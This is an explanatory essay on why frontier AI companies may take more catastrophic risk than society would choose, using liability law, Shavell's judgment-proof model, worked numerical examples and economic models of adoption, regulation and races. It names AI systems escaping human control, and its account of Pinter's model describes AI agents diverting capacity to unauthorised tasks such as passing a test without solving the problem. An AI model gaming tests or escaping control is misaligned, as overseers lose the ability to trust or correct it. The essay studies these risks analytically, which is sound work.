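# Private Gains and Shared Catastrophic Losses in Frontier AI Development

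## How a company can gain from a risk that others bear

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their founders, staff and investors stand to become very rich if the technology succeeds. If one of their systems helped someone release a new pathogen, or escaped human control, most of the damage would fall on people who own no shares in the company and had no say in what it built. The damage could far exceed the company's assets. Economists and lawyers disagree about how much this asymmetry distorts companies' decisions and what would reduce it. Some philosophers also ask whether the asymmetry is unfair in itself.

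A company can gain from a risk that others bear whenever it can do more harm than it can pay for. This problem is older than AI, and most of the concepts for analysing it come from decades-old work on corporations and accidents.

### Shares, options and limited liability

Equity means ownership of a company. A shareholder owns a fraction of what remains after the company has paid its workers, suppliers and lenders, so shareholders gain most when the company thrives and lose first when it fails. Technology companies also pay staff partly in stock options, which give the holder the right to buy a share later at a price the company sets now. If that price is $83 and the share rises to $100, the employee can buy it, sell it at once and keep $17. If the share becomes worthless, the employee doesn't use the option.

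Anthropic's stock-market debut on 19 November 2026 gives an idea of how large the private gains can be. The company sold shares at $83 and ended the day with a market value of about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Employees held around 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, according to company filings cited by Cameron (2026) in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. At the offer price, those options were worth about $144 billion on paper. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, put the average employee's stake above $40 million and noted that the seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which changes who receives the gain but not who bears the loss. An employee with a $2.91 option has about $80 a share to lose and is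 in nearly the same position as a shareholder, while a new recruit whose option carries today's price gains if the shares rise but loses nothing on the option if they fall.

Shareholders' losses are limited too. Someone who pays $100 for stock can lose the $100, but if the company's debts exceed its assets, nobody can make the shareholder pay the rest. *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985), the classic economic defence of this rule, argues roughly that strangers could not pool capital on a large scale without it. If every share put the owner's whole fortune at stake, a wealthy person would buy into very few companies and watch each one closely. She would also have to watch her fellow shareholders, because she would owe more if they were poor. A share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, so it would have no single market price. Spreading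 money over many companies, which now reduces an investor's risk, would increase it. And managers would turn down risky projects that were worth doing on average, because a single failure could ruin the owners.

Someone still bears the loss that shareholders escape. A bank that lends to a risky company can charge more interest, and a supplier can raise its prices, so these creditors are paid in advance for the risk. Accident victims never negotiated with the company, so they receive no such payment. Easterbrook and Fischel accept that this is "a real cost of limited liability", though they think companies' incentives to buy insurance keep it small. They also concede that insurance policies exclude very large losses, so their defence of limited liability is weakest for catastrophes.

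In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman proposed keeping limited liability towards lenders but dropping it for torts, the civil wrongs for which courts award damages. Shareholders would owe unpaid damages in proportion to their ownership, so the owner of 5% of a hotel company with $200 million of unpaid fire claims would owe $10 million. They argue that shares could go on trading much as before, since nobody would have to cover for a poorer co-owner. They thought that settling the question would require evidence nobody had, but that the burden of proof now lay with defenders of the existing rule. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, still takes the older view. It describes limited liability as a subsidy to entrepreneurship that benefits society, and points out that it doesn't remove liability altogether. The company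 itself must pay damages up to the value of everything it has, and courts can sometimes hold the owners liable too.

### Externalities, moral hazard and the judgment-proof problem

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that produced it, such as the harm from factory smoke. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that training and deploying frontier AI systems creates externalities, because developers do not bear the resulting risks, and that the standard remedy is to make them bear the cost. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. A driver with full insurance may park less carefully, and a bank that expects a rescue like those of 2008 may lend more recklessly.

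A company can gain from a risk that others bear even without an insurer or a government behind it, if the harm it might do exceeds its assets. The legal economist Steven Shavell analyzed the consequences mathematically in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He uses "judgment-proof" for anyone who cannot pay all the damages a court could award. The term sometimes means a person with no assets, but in Shavell's sense even a trillion-dollar company is judgment-proof against a large enough disaster. He observes that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because they would pay $30,000 either way.

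In the model, a company chooses a level of care, x, measured by what it costs. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises. An accident does harm L, and the company has assets y. Society does best when the company chooses the x that minimises

x + p(x)L,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that must pay for any accident it causes, and that looks only at its own expected money, minimises

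x + p(x)y

whenever y is smaller than L. If its assets equal a tenth of the harm, it receives only a tenth of the benefit of each further precaution, and it stops taking precautions too early. With low enough assets it takes none at all.

Shavell illustrates two resulting mistakes with an electric utility that has $100 million and is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and if it does build the plant, it may spend too little on safety. It will also be reluctant to insure. For the person with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go towards damages he would never have had to pay.

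Under strict liability a company pays whenever it causes harm, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell shows that negligence is better at inducing care from companies with too few assets to pay for the harm they cause, because a company that meets the standard owes nothing. But since a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, negligence gives it no reason to consider whether to run the activity at all. Weil raises a further difficulty with AI, which is that a negligence standard requires only established safety practices, and nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe.

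Limited liability worsens this problem but is not its root cause. Easterbrook and Fischel note that moral hazard exists whenever someone lacks the assets to cover their expected liabilities. Hansmann and Kraakman, who disagree with them on most other things, accept that unlimited liability only raises the limit on owners' losses to the point where the owners go bankrupt.

### A worked example

Some invented figures show how large the effect can be. A company worth $800 billion can launch a new AI system that has a 5% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. If the damage occurs, the company hands over everything it has to the victims. If it doesn't, shareholders gain $200 billion and customers gain $100 billion beyond what they pay. If the company does not launch, nobody gains or loses.

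| | Launch succeeds | Disaster | Expected result at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +$200 billion | −$800 billion | +$150 billion |
| Customers | +$100 billion | 0 | +$95 billion |
| Victims, after compensation | 0 | −$9,200 billion | −$460 billion |
| Society as a whole | +$300 billion | −$10,000 billion | −$215 billion |

The shareholders' expected gain is $150 billion (95% of $200 billion minus 5% of $800 billion), while society's expected loss is $215 billion (95% of $300 billion minus 5% of $10 trillion). The company's $800 billion passes from shareholders to victims, so it changes who bears the loss but not the total. Shareholders who care only about expected returns will want the launch, even though society as a whole would be better off without it.

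A party's break-even risk is the probability of disaster at which it is indifferent between going ahead and stopping. At that probability, p, the expected gain equals the expected loss:

gain × (1 − p) = loss × p, and so p = gain ÷ (gain + loss).

The break-even risk is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20%, for shareholders and 300 ÷ 10,300, or about 2.9%, for society. If the risk lies between those two figures, the company profits on average from a launch that society should refuse.

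Making the company pay for all the damage, even if it somehow could, would deter some launches that society would expect to gain from, because the company would bear all of the harm but collect only two-thirds of the benefit. Its break-even risk would be 200 ÷ 10,200, or about 2%, compared with 2.9% for society. At a risk of 2.5%, society would expect to gain about $43 billion from the launch, but the company would expect to lose $55 billion and would stay out. Weil's answer is to subsidise the benefits directly and leave the liability in place. In the example, paying the company $100 billion on success would raise its break-even risk to society's level.

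Over-deterrence matters more when the benefits that the company cannot capture are larger. If customers would gain $2 trillion instead of $100 billion, society's break-even risk would rise to about 18%, close to the shareholders' 20%, and full liability without a subsidy would block many worthwhile launches. People who expect enormous public benefits from AI therefore have a coherent reason to worry less about the asymmetry, provided they are right about the benefits.

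Richer companies also accept less risk because they have more to lose, as Shavell's model predicts. With the same stakes, a start-up worth $100 billion would go ahead at any risk below 67%, while a company worth $1.75 trillion, Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, would go ahead at any risk below about 10%. Even the richer company would accept more than three times the risk that society should.

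The same numbers illustrate Shavell's point about care. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth $10 billion to the shareholders and $103 billion to society. Suppose the company has already decided to launch and could cut the risk from 5% to 4% by spending $30 billion on testing. It would lose money, even though the testing's value to society would be more than three times its cost.

Real decision-makers have more varied incentives than the shareholders in this example. An employee whose only stake is new stock options would, judging by money alone, favour the launch at any risk short of certain failure. But Easterbrook and Fischel point out that managers cannot spread their careers over many firms as investors spread their savings, so a company's collapse hurts them more than it hurts a typical shareholder. The example also overstates what liability law can achieve, because a market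 value of $800 billion mostly reflects expected future profits, and those expectations would shrink, perhaps to very little, on the day the company caused a $10 trillion disaster.

### Losing investors' money, harming outsiders, and leaving nobody to pay

Arguments about "the risks" of AI companies often conflate different kinds of loss. A company may lose its investors' money because its models do not sell or its data centres cost too much. Those investors agreed to the risk and could price it. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that Anthropic gave 93 of the 335 pages of its October 2026 share-sale filing to risk factors. The filing covers deadly weapons and AI systems that act on their own, but as things that could reduce the value of the shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words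 on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it says little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second kind of prospectus. The gap is unsurprising because the filing's legal purpose is to inform buyers of shares.

A company can do more harm to outsiders than it can pay for, and this has happened. Hansmann and Kraakman describe the asbestos maker Johns-Manville, which put $1.7 billion, the bulk of its value, into a trust for the people its products had injured. The trust ran out after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, and the remaining claims had an estimated value of $6 billion. As yardsticks for AI, Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, uses Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A company worth $800 billion might be able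 to pay for a disaster like Katrina, but it could not pay for one like the pandemic. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes a much lower test, whether a frontier company could pay about $20 billion, because insurers could feasibly cover most or all of that. The largest companies may well pass this test and still be unable to pay for the disasters that worry people most.

Some disasters would leave nobody to pay damages or receive them. Weil distinguishes an award that would bankrupt the company from harm so disruptive that the legal system no longer functions. Human extinction is the extreme case. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median estimate among more than 2,500 AI experts was a 5% probability that AI causes an extinction-level event. (That estimate is for AI as a whole, so it matches the 5% for a single launch in the worked example only by coincidence.) A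 larger company or compensation fund would help the victims of a $10 trillion accident, but neither would help after an extinction, when no threat to collect damages could be carried out.

### Four questions

Arrangements for dealing with these risks differ in who receives the gains, who bears the losses, who decides, and whether they change conduct before a disaster or only assign blame after it. In the worked example, shareholders and customers gain, and strangers bear 92% of the damage.

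Shareholders own the company, but Easterbrook and Fischel observe that investors with small stakes in many firms have neither the expertise nor the incentive to supervise managers. Executives and directors therefore make the launch decision, and their choice depends in large part on what they own and whom they answer to.

Measures that look alike on paper can differ in whether they change a company's conduct before an accident. A public fund for accident victims would compensate them without changing the company's incentives. Safety regulation acts before the harm, but Shavell notes that a company that follows the rules still pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it may continue an activity that it ought to drop. The threat of prison can deter people whom the loss of the company's assets would not. Damages are due only after the harm, but they can influence a company's decisions beforehand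 if it expects to pay them. Weil judges a liability rule by whether it creates that expectation, which legislation can do before any court has heard a case.

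## Economic models of when companies take more risk than society would choose

In the worked example, shareholders would accept a 20% risk of disaster and society only 2.9%. Economists measure the same gap in more detailed models. They compare what companies do when they count only their own gains and losses with what a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's, would do. Apart from models of races, in which developers hurry because of one another, these models differ mainly in what the company decides: whether to adopt a technology, when to release a product, or how much computing capacity to build.

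### What a planner would accept

A planner would not insist on zero risk, and on some assumptions would accept a great deal of it. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considers AI that could speed up economic growth but could also kill everyone. Markus Academy (2023) summarised the simplest version of the model in notes on an earlier talk. The planner chooses how many years to use AI. Each year of use makes people richer and adds to the chance of extinction, and the planner maximises

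probability of survival × utility from consumption,

where utility is a measure of how well off people are. This implies a stopping rule. Another year is worth having as long as

g > δ × v,

where g is the growth in consumption that the year brings, δ is the year's extinction risk, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. Sooner or later the planner stops.

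How soon depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. With more curvature, each doubling adds less than the one before and well-being approaches a ceiling. Suppose that a year of AI use raises consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, and that a year of life is now worth six years' consumption. The rule then gives very different answers:

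| What each doubling of consumption adds | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the planner would not start at all in any of the three cases.

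Longer lives change the answer because the gain, like the loss from extinction, is measured in years of life. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years and left consumption unchanged, a planner who cared only about people now alive would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction, regardless of the curvature of utility. For a 10% gain in life expectancy, the limit would be about 9%. A planner who also cared about future generations would accept much less risk, since extinction would deprive those generations of everything. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, similarly summarizes Jones's result as showing that explosive growth outweighs the existential risk only if utility is close to logarithmic or people expect to live much longer.

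So a company that runs a 5% risk of catastrophe isn't necessarily taking more risk than society would choose. Claiming that it is requires an assumption about the benefits, and that assumption matters more than most details of the model. Thompson reports that a 2025 paper by Jones estimates it would be worthwhile to spend at least 1% of GDP every year on making AI safer.

### Adopting a technology before anyone knows whether it is dangerous

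Jones's planner knows the odds from the start, whereas in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) society learns about the danger over time, which gives it a reason to wait.

Their economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors find that they cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to withdraw even after it became clear that they harmed learning. A planner should switch a sector when

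extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if the disaster comes.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a danger, if one exists, would come to light, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck with the new technology. The loss covers the future damage and the output the old technology would have kept producing. Each year in which no danger comes to light lowers μ, so the safest sectors should switch first and the others follow as confidence grows.

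To estimate how slow adoption might be, they assume a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous and an average wait of 20 years for a danger to appear. They also assume that half of the sectors using the technology would then be stuck with it, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions μ, the probability that the technology is dangerous, falls to about 8% after 20 years without a danger appearing and 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

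In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly, but only when the damage it does exceeds what it produces. A more capable technology is also more damaging, so faster growth increases the harm if society can't stop using it. Faster growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay barely reduces them. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth raises the best rate of adoption.

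A private firm follows the same rule but counts only the damage it expects to bear itself, rather than the damage to society, so it switches too early. In the paper's illustration, the private damage is the square root of the social damage (both as multiples of output), so a firm in the most dangerous sector counts less than half of the harm. Solving the firms' condition with these figures gives full adoption after roughly 30 years at the lower growth rate and 40 at the higher, one or two decades earlier than the planner would choose.

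Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for social media platforms. A platform might be among the first to adopt when it should be among the last. A tax on using the technology can correct both mistakes if the government sets it separately for each sector, equal to the expected damage that firms ignore. In the most dangerous sector, the tax would begin at about 99% of output using the slower-growth figures, which is close to a ban. A single tax rate for all sectors can delay adoption but cannot change its order. To change the order, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a regulatory sandbox, which would let low-damage sectors choose freely whether to adopt and make the rest wait until the technology has a longer record.

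The case for waiting depends on how society learns. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that dangers come to light at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. If people discover harms mainly by using it, waiting teaches them less. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, in their work on AI regulation, describe an argument by the economist Joshua Gans that faster adoption may then be best, provided that society can reverse it. One response is to look for a rule that does tolerably well either way. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a result by Koh and Sanguanmoo that a speed limit that adapts as society learns gives the best worst-case guarantee.

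The model also takes as given that firms bear only part of the damage. The firms in it use AI rather than develop it.

### Taxes after the harm, taxes before it, and tests

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023, revised 2024) models why an AI developer might take more risk than society would choose. The developer decides how far to push an algorithm beyond the current state of the art, and the further it goes, the less anyone knows about the harm that might follow. It can release the product to everyone at once, or test it on a small group first and withdraw it if the results are bad.

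There are N households. The developer charges each user the full value of the product to that user, so it takes into account any harm that users expect to suffer themselves. It does not take into account harm to bystanders, except in so far as it is a bystander too. If u is what the product is worth to a user and e is the expected harm that each use does to each person, then

the developer releases if u > e,

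the planner releases if u > (N + 1) × e.

The developer and the planner agree about products that are nearly harmless and about products so harmful that even the developer would suffer too much. In the wide range between, the developer releases products that the planner would test first and keeps selling products that the planner would withdraw. Because the planner is more willing to test and withdraw products, it may sometimes want a more ambitious algorithm than the developer would build.

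The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that someone does to others. If the government charges it after the harm and the developer can always pay, the developer makes the same choices as the planner. Under limited liability, which Guerreiro and colleagues model by capping the tax at the developer's revenue, the developer ignores all harm above the cap. Suppose a product would earn $10 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of doing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the product should not be released. But the developer would owe at most $10 billion, and only if the damage occurs, so it expects to pay $1 billion on average and releases the product. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem applied to a tax instead of a court award.

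The government can avoid this problem by taxing the developer for the expected $20 billion of harm at release, whether or not anything goes wrong. The tax would take all of the developer's revenue, so the developer wouldn't release the product. The cap never matters for a product worth releasing, because its expected harm is smaller than its revenue.

In practice, the government would have to charge developers huge sums for harm that usually never happens, and enforce payment. It would also have to estimate the risk while experts disagree about it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of neural networks. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a perfect tax must correct for the difference between the regulator's beliefs and the developer's. The regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs, and a developer who is asked will pretend to be pessimistic to lower its tax.

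This objection is weaker than it sounds for the release decision. The regulator can charge the developer based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm to all N households. The disagreement then affects only the harm that the developer expects to suffer itself, one part in N + 1. The disagreement is a more serious problem earlier, when the developer decides what to build. An optimistic developer expects the evidence to turn out well and the later tax to be low, so it may build something riskier than society would choose.

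Optimism weakens a tax charged after the harm far more, even if the developer could pay it in full, because the tax deters only to the extent that the developer expects to pay it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) note in a later version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that, in the extreme case, a developer who is sure the product will hurt nobody always wants to release it. Liability likewise won't deter a founder who sincerely thinks that catastrophe is impossible.

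They therefore prefer testing followed by approval. The regulator lets a low-risk product go straight to market but orders a limited trial for a riskier one, then uses the evidence to decide whether to allow a full release. This policy takes effect before any harm occurs and does not depend on the developer's wealth or beliefs. In the 2024 revision it is only second best, since developers can still choose to build something too risky. The regulator could prevent that by threatening to refuse every product except the ideal one, but nobody would believe the threat, because a regulator who cares about welfare will want to approve a useful product once it exists.

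The 2025 version reaches a stronger conclusion, that testing and approval achieve the social optimum, partly because it leaves out the choice that caused the problem in the 2024 version. The developer already has an algorithm and decides only how widely to release it. The 2025 version also drops the analysis of limited liability. The 2024 result looks like the better guide to frontier AI, where companies make their riskiest choices while deciding what to train.

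Approval has working precedents in finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up a sandbox for new financial products in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have since followed. But a financial trial with a few hundred customers can do only limited harm. Both versions assume that a trial is reversible and that its effects stay small. These assumptions fit badly with a system that could escape control during the test, or that nobody misuses until it reaches millions of people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has drawn the opposite lesson from the difficulty of foreseeing harms, telling an interviewer that the way to deal with them is to "ship product and learn".

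Not all economists favour prior approval. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models how companies divide their research among competing technologies. It finds that liability and other measures applied after the harm do better than prior restrictions in many scenarios, because they can respond to what people have learned in the meantime. This advantage is large when a company can survive and pay for the harm, but much smaller when the first clear evidence of danger is the catastrophe itself.

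### Investors who take the danger as given

A company may take too much risk even if its owners share fully in the loss. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements economist's working paper dated 25 November, describes an economy of many small firms that buy computing capacity and hand it over to AI agents. Each agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the problem that the test was for. The more capacity the agents divert across the whole economy, the likelier a common loss that destroys part of everybody's income. With total diversion X, the probability of that loss is

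q = 1 − e^(−ξX),

where ξ measures how sensitive the danger is to diversion.

Investors know that the loss may come and allow for it when they value future dividends. But each firm is too small to affect q noticeably, so it treats q as given and adds capacity until the cost of one more unit equals the extra dividends. A planner would also deduct the harm from three effects that the firm ignores. First, more capacity means more diversion, which makes the common loss likelier. Second, a likelier loss lowers the return on useful work, which tempts the agents to divert still more. Third, when all firms expand together, they bid up wages, which also makes useful work less profitable and diversion relatively more attractive.

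If there is only one sector and the feedback from risk to diversion isn't strong enough to become runaway, all three effects lead firms to build too much. In Pinter's numerical illustration, the best level of capacity is about 14% below the market level, and the last unit that firms install costs roughly 42% more than it is worth to society.

Adding a second sector can reverse this result. In Pinter's example, one sector makes software, another makes consumer devices, and people use the two products together. If the device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software relatively scarce. The price of software rises, which makes useful work more rewarding for the software firms' agents, so they divert less of their capacity. Software agents divert 61% of their capacity and device agents only 0.25%, so the improvement in software outweighs the small extra diversion in devices.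 The market therefore builds too little AI capacity for devices, though still too much for software.

This matters for proposals to tax computing capacity. In the example, a small charge on software firms' capacity raises welfare, but a charge on device firms' capacity lowers it. A uniform charge raises welfare, and does so in all 27 combinations of reward settings that Pinter tried. The reversal is therefore more an argument against taxing the wrong sector than against taxing capacity. It also disappears when customers can easily substitute one product for the other.

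Nobody has measured how large the problem is. Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values and collected twelve sets of answers. Their central estimates imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. But two of the 36 additional scenarios that the AI models supplied imply yearly chances of about 68% and 83%. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory, and the low figures for diversion mostly reflect the AI models' own assumptions.

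The assumption that each firm is tiny fits the thousands of businesses that buy AI services, but it fits the few frontier developers less well because any of them could noticeably change the world's risk and would know it.

### How much of the gain do companies keep?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that each firm keeps everything it produces as profit, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer charges users the product's full value. If those assumptions are far from the truth, companies could take too little risk rather than too much, because they would bear some of the losses while most of the gains went to other people.

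The best-known estimate suggests that innovators capture very little of the value they create. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* describes work published in 2004 by the economist William Nordhaus, who put their share at about 2.2% for the nonfarm business sector over the whole postwar period. Innovators capture about 7% of the value at first, but their share then declines. Nearly all of the rest goes to consumers.

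In the worked example, the company kept $200 billion from a successful launch, or two-thirds of the value. If $200 billion were only 2.2% of the value, a successful launch would be worth about $9.1 trillion to society. With everything else unchanged:

| | Company keeps 67% | Company keeps 2.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain from success | $300 billion | $9,091 billion |
| Shareholders' break-even risk | 20% | 20% |
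| Society's break-even risk | 2.9% | 48% |
| Society's expected result at 5% risk | −$215 billion | +$8,136 billion |
| Value to society of cutting the risk by one point | $103 billion | $191 billion |
| Value to shareholders of cutting the risk by one point | $10 billion | $10 billion |

Society should now accept more than twice as much risk as the shareholders would. A company takes too much risk when its share of the gains is larger than its share of the losses, and too little when it is smaller. Here the company can pay $800 billion of a $10 trillion disaster, or 8%, so it takes too much risk if it keeps 67% of the gains and too little if it keeps 2.2%. With the 2.2% share, it would take too much risk only if the disaster cost more than about $36 trillion, because $800 billion is 2.2% of that amount. That threshold is more than twice the estimated cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the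 United States.

The 2.2% figure may not be right for frontier AI. It is an average over decades and across industries, and a handful of companies selling something that everyone needs might keep much more of the value they create. At any share above 8%, the company in the example again takes more risk than society would choose. Investors seem to be betting on a high share or on enormous benefits. If Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion were 2.2% of what its work will be worth to the world, the total would be about $80 trillion. Investors made the same bet between 1995 and 2000, when the value of "new economy" companies rose by roughly $6 trillion. Nordhaus calculated that this rise would have made sense if those companies could keep 90% of the value they created.

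For ordinary accidents, which a company can pay for in full, Nordhaus's figure is a serious objection to the idea that private profit makes companies reckless. The company bears all of the damage but keeps only a small share of the benefit, so if anything it will turn down projects that society would want. Heavier liability would make this worse unless it came with subsidies like those Weil proposes.

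However, the objection applies much less to how carefully a company launches than to whether it launches. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth ten times as much to society as to shareholders in the original example and nineteen times as much in the new one (see the last two rows of the table). The gap is wider in the new example because a disaster would also destroy larger benefits. A company could therefore be too reluctant to launch and still spend far too little on safety once it decided to launch.

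The loss from extinction would far exceed the $36 trillion threshold. Spread over roughly eight billion people, $36 trillion comes to $4,500 each, and hardly anyone would value a life so low. At $1 million a life, the loss would be $8,000 trillion, and society's break-even risk would fall to about 0.1%, while the shareholders' would stay at 20%. So even if innovators keep only a fiftieth of the value they create, a company that considers only its own financial gains and losses is much too willing to risk extinction. This conclusion could fail only if, as Jones's model allows, the benefits include many more years of life for everyone.

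## Does it matter that developers would die in the same catastrophe?

In the models so far, a company's owners can lose only money. But human extinction would also kill them, along with the company's executives, its staff and all their children. Profits would be useless to them then, so even a purely selfish developer seems to have a strong reason to be careful.

*Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), a guide for donors, compares AI companies to chemical companies polluting rivers. In a comment on the guide, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett replied that an existential risk falls on developers as well as on society, so it is unclear why fully rational and informed developers would race dangerously. He thinks the main problem is that the long-run effects of widespread AI use are hard to predict. If he is right, governments should put more effort into studying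 AI's effects and less into taxing or restraining companies.

Barnett's argument is about incentives. A related argument about fairness is that people who run the same risk as everyone else don't seem to be exploiting anyone. Either claim could be true without the other.

### One life against a private gain

Suppose a founder values the rest of her life at 1 and expects success to add 0.1 to it, through money, fame or the satisfaction of the work. Launching risks her life for that gain, so the highest risk of catastrophe she would accept is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%. If success would add only 0.01, her limit is about 1%. Both limits are below the 20% that shareholders accepted in the worked example, when they had only money to lose, so fear of death does restrain her.

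The prospect of dying in the catastrophe does not restrain the founder enough. When the disaster was extinction and each life was valued at $1 million, society's limit was about 0.1%. The founder's limits are higher because she counts only her own death among eight billion. If she loves her family and regards extinction as five times as bad as her own death, her 9% limit falls to 2%. It would fall to society's limit only if she regarded extinction as about a hundred times as bad as her own death.

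Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that most of the harm of extinction falls on other people, so even someone who badly wants humanity to survive may take more risk for private gain than society would choose. In one of her examples, a person deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model yet thinks there is a 1% chance that it will endanger everyone. Calling off the deployment would wreck the person's career. Stopping would make sense to them only if they cared about humanity's future a hundred times as much as about that career, and they don't care even ten times as much.

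Grace adds that a developer's personal stake in avoiding the danger is even weaker if someone else would take the same risk anyway. An engineer might gain a hundredth of the value of her life from joining an AI company that she thinks has a 10% chance of killing everyone even without her. She would not start such a project herself, because her gain justifies at most a 1% risk of death. But if joining raises the danger only from 10% to 10.1%, her gain outweighs the added risk. Elon Musk, who had warned that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, gave a similar reason in 2025 for building it himself. He said it was happening whether he took part or not, and that he would "rather be a participant."

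*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the book's online supplement, tries to explain why people are building it when they would die too. It quotes Musk but doubts that calculations like his explain most developers' behaviour. It puts more weight on optimism, on getting used to enormous risks, and on people repeating warnings they only half believe. Inventors have often died of their own mistakes, as the rocket pioneer Max Valier did in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded.

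Barnett could accept much of this, since it attributes the problem to people's beliefs. But ignorance does more damage when several companies each estimate the danger and decide separately, because the most optimistic company is the most willing to launch, and its mistake endangers everyone. More research would help, but the company most in need of correction may resist the evidence because it has the most to lose by accepting it.

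### When a rival would take the risk anyway

Grace's point about other people taking the same risk has a stark mathematical version. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper revised in May 2026, considers two racers, each able to deploy a powerful AI system first or let the other do it. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and the winner gets a prize worth V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, and each racer loses D. If the loser of the race gets none of the prize, then

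deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I,

letting the rival deploy is worth −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving πV − I. A racer therefore deploys whenever the expected prize, πV, exceeds the cost, I, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Some invented figures make this easier to see. The prize is $800 billion, deployment costs $100 billion, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%:

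| Expected result for one racer | Catastrophe costs each racer $10 trillion | Catastrophe costs each racer $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −$380 billion | −$9,380 billion |
| Let the rival deploy | −$1,000 billion | −$10,000 billion |
| Advantage of deploying | $620 billion | $620 billion |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

For some prizes, each racer would be better off if nobody deployed, yet each prefers deploying to letting the other do so. Tan calls this range of prizes the "suicide region". With a $10 trillion catastrophe, racers will deploy for any prize above $111 billion, though a racer expects to come out ahead only if the prize is above $1.2 trillion. A worse catastrophe raises the $1.2 trillion threshold but not the $111 billion one, so the region grows. Tan's planner, who counts both racers' losses but not those of the billions of people outside the race, would deploy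 only for a prize above $2.3 trillion.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will certainly deploy. Suppose instead that the rival might hold back, and that if both do, neither gains or loses anything. In the example with a $10 trillion catastrophe, a racer should wait if it sees more than a 62% chance of the rival holding back. With a $100 trillion catastrophe, that threshold falls to 6.2%. So the size of the catastrophe does deter racers who see some chance of mutual restraint, because a worse catastrophe lowers the chance they need to justify waiting.

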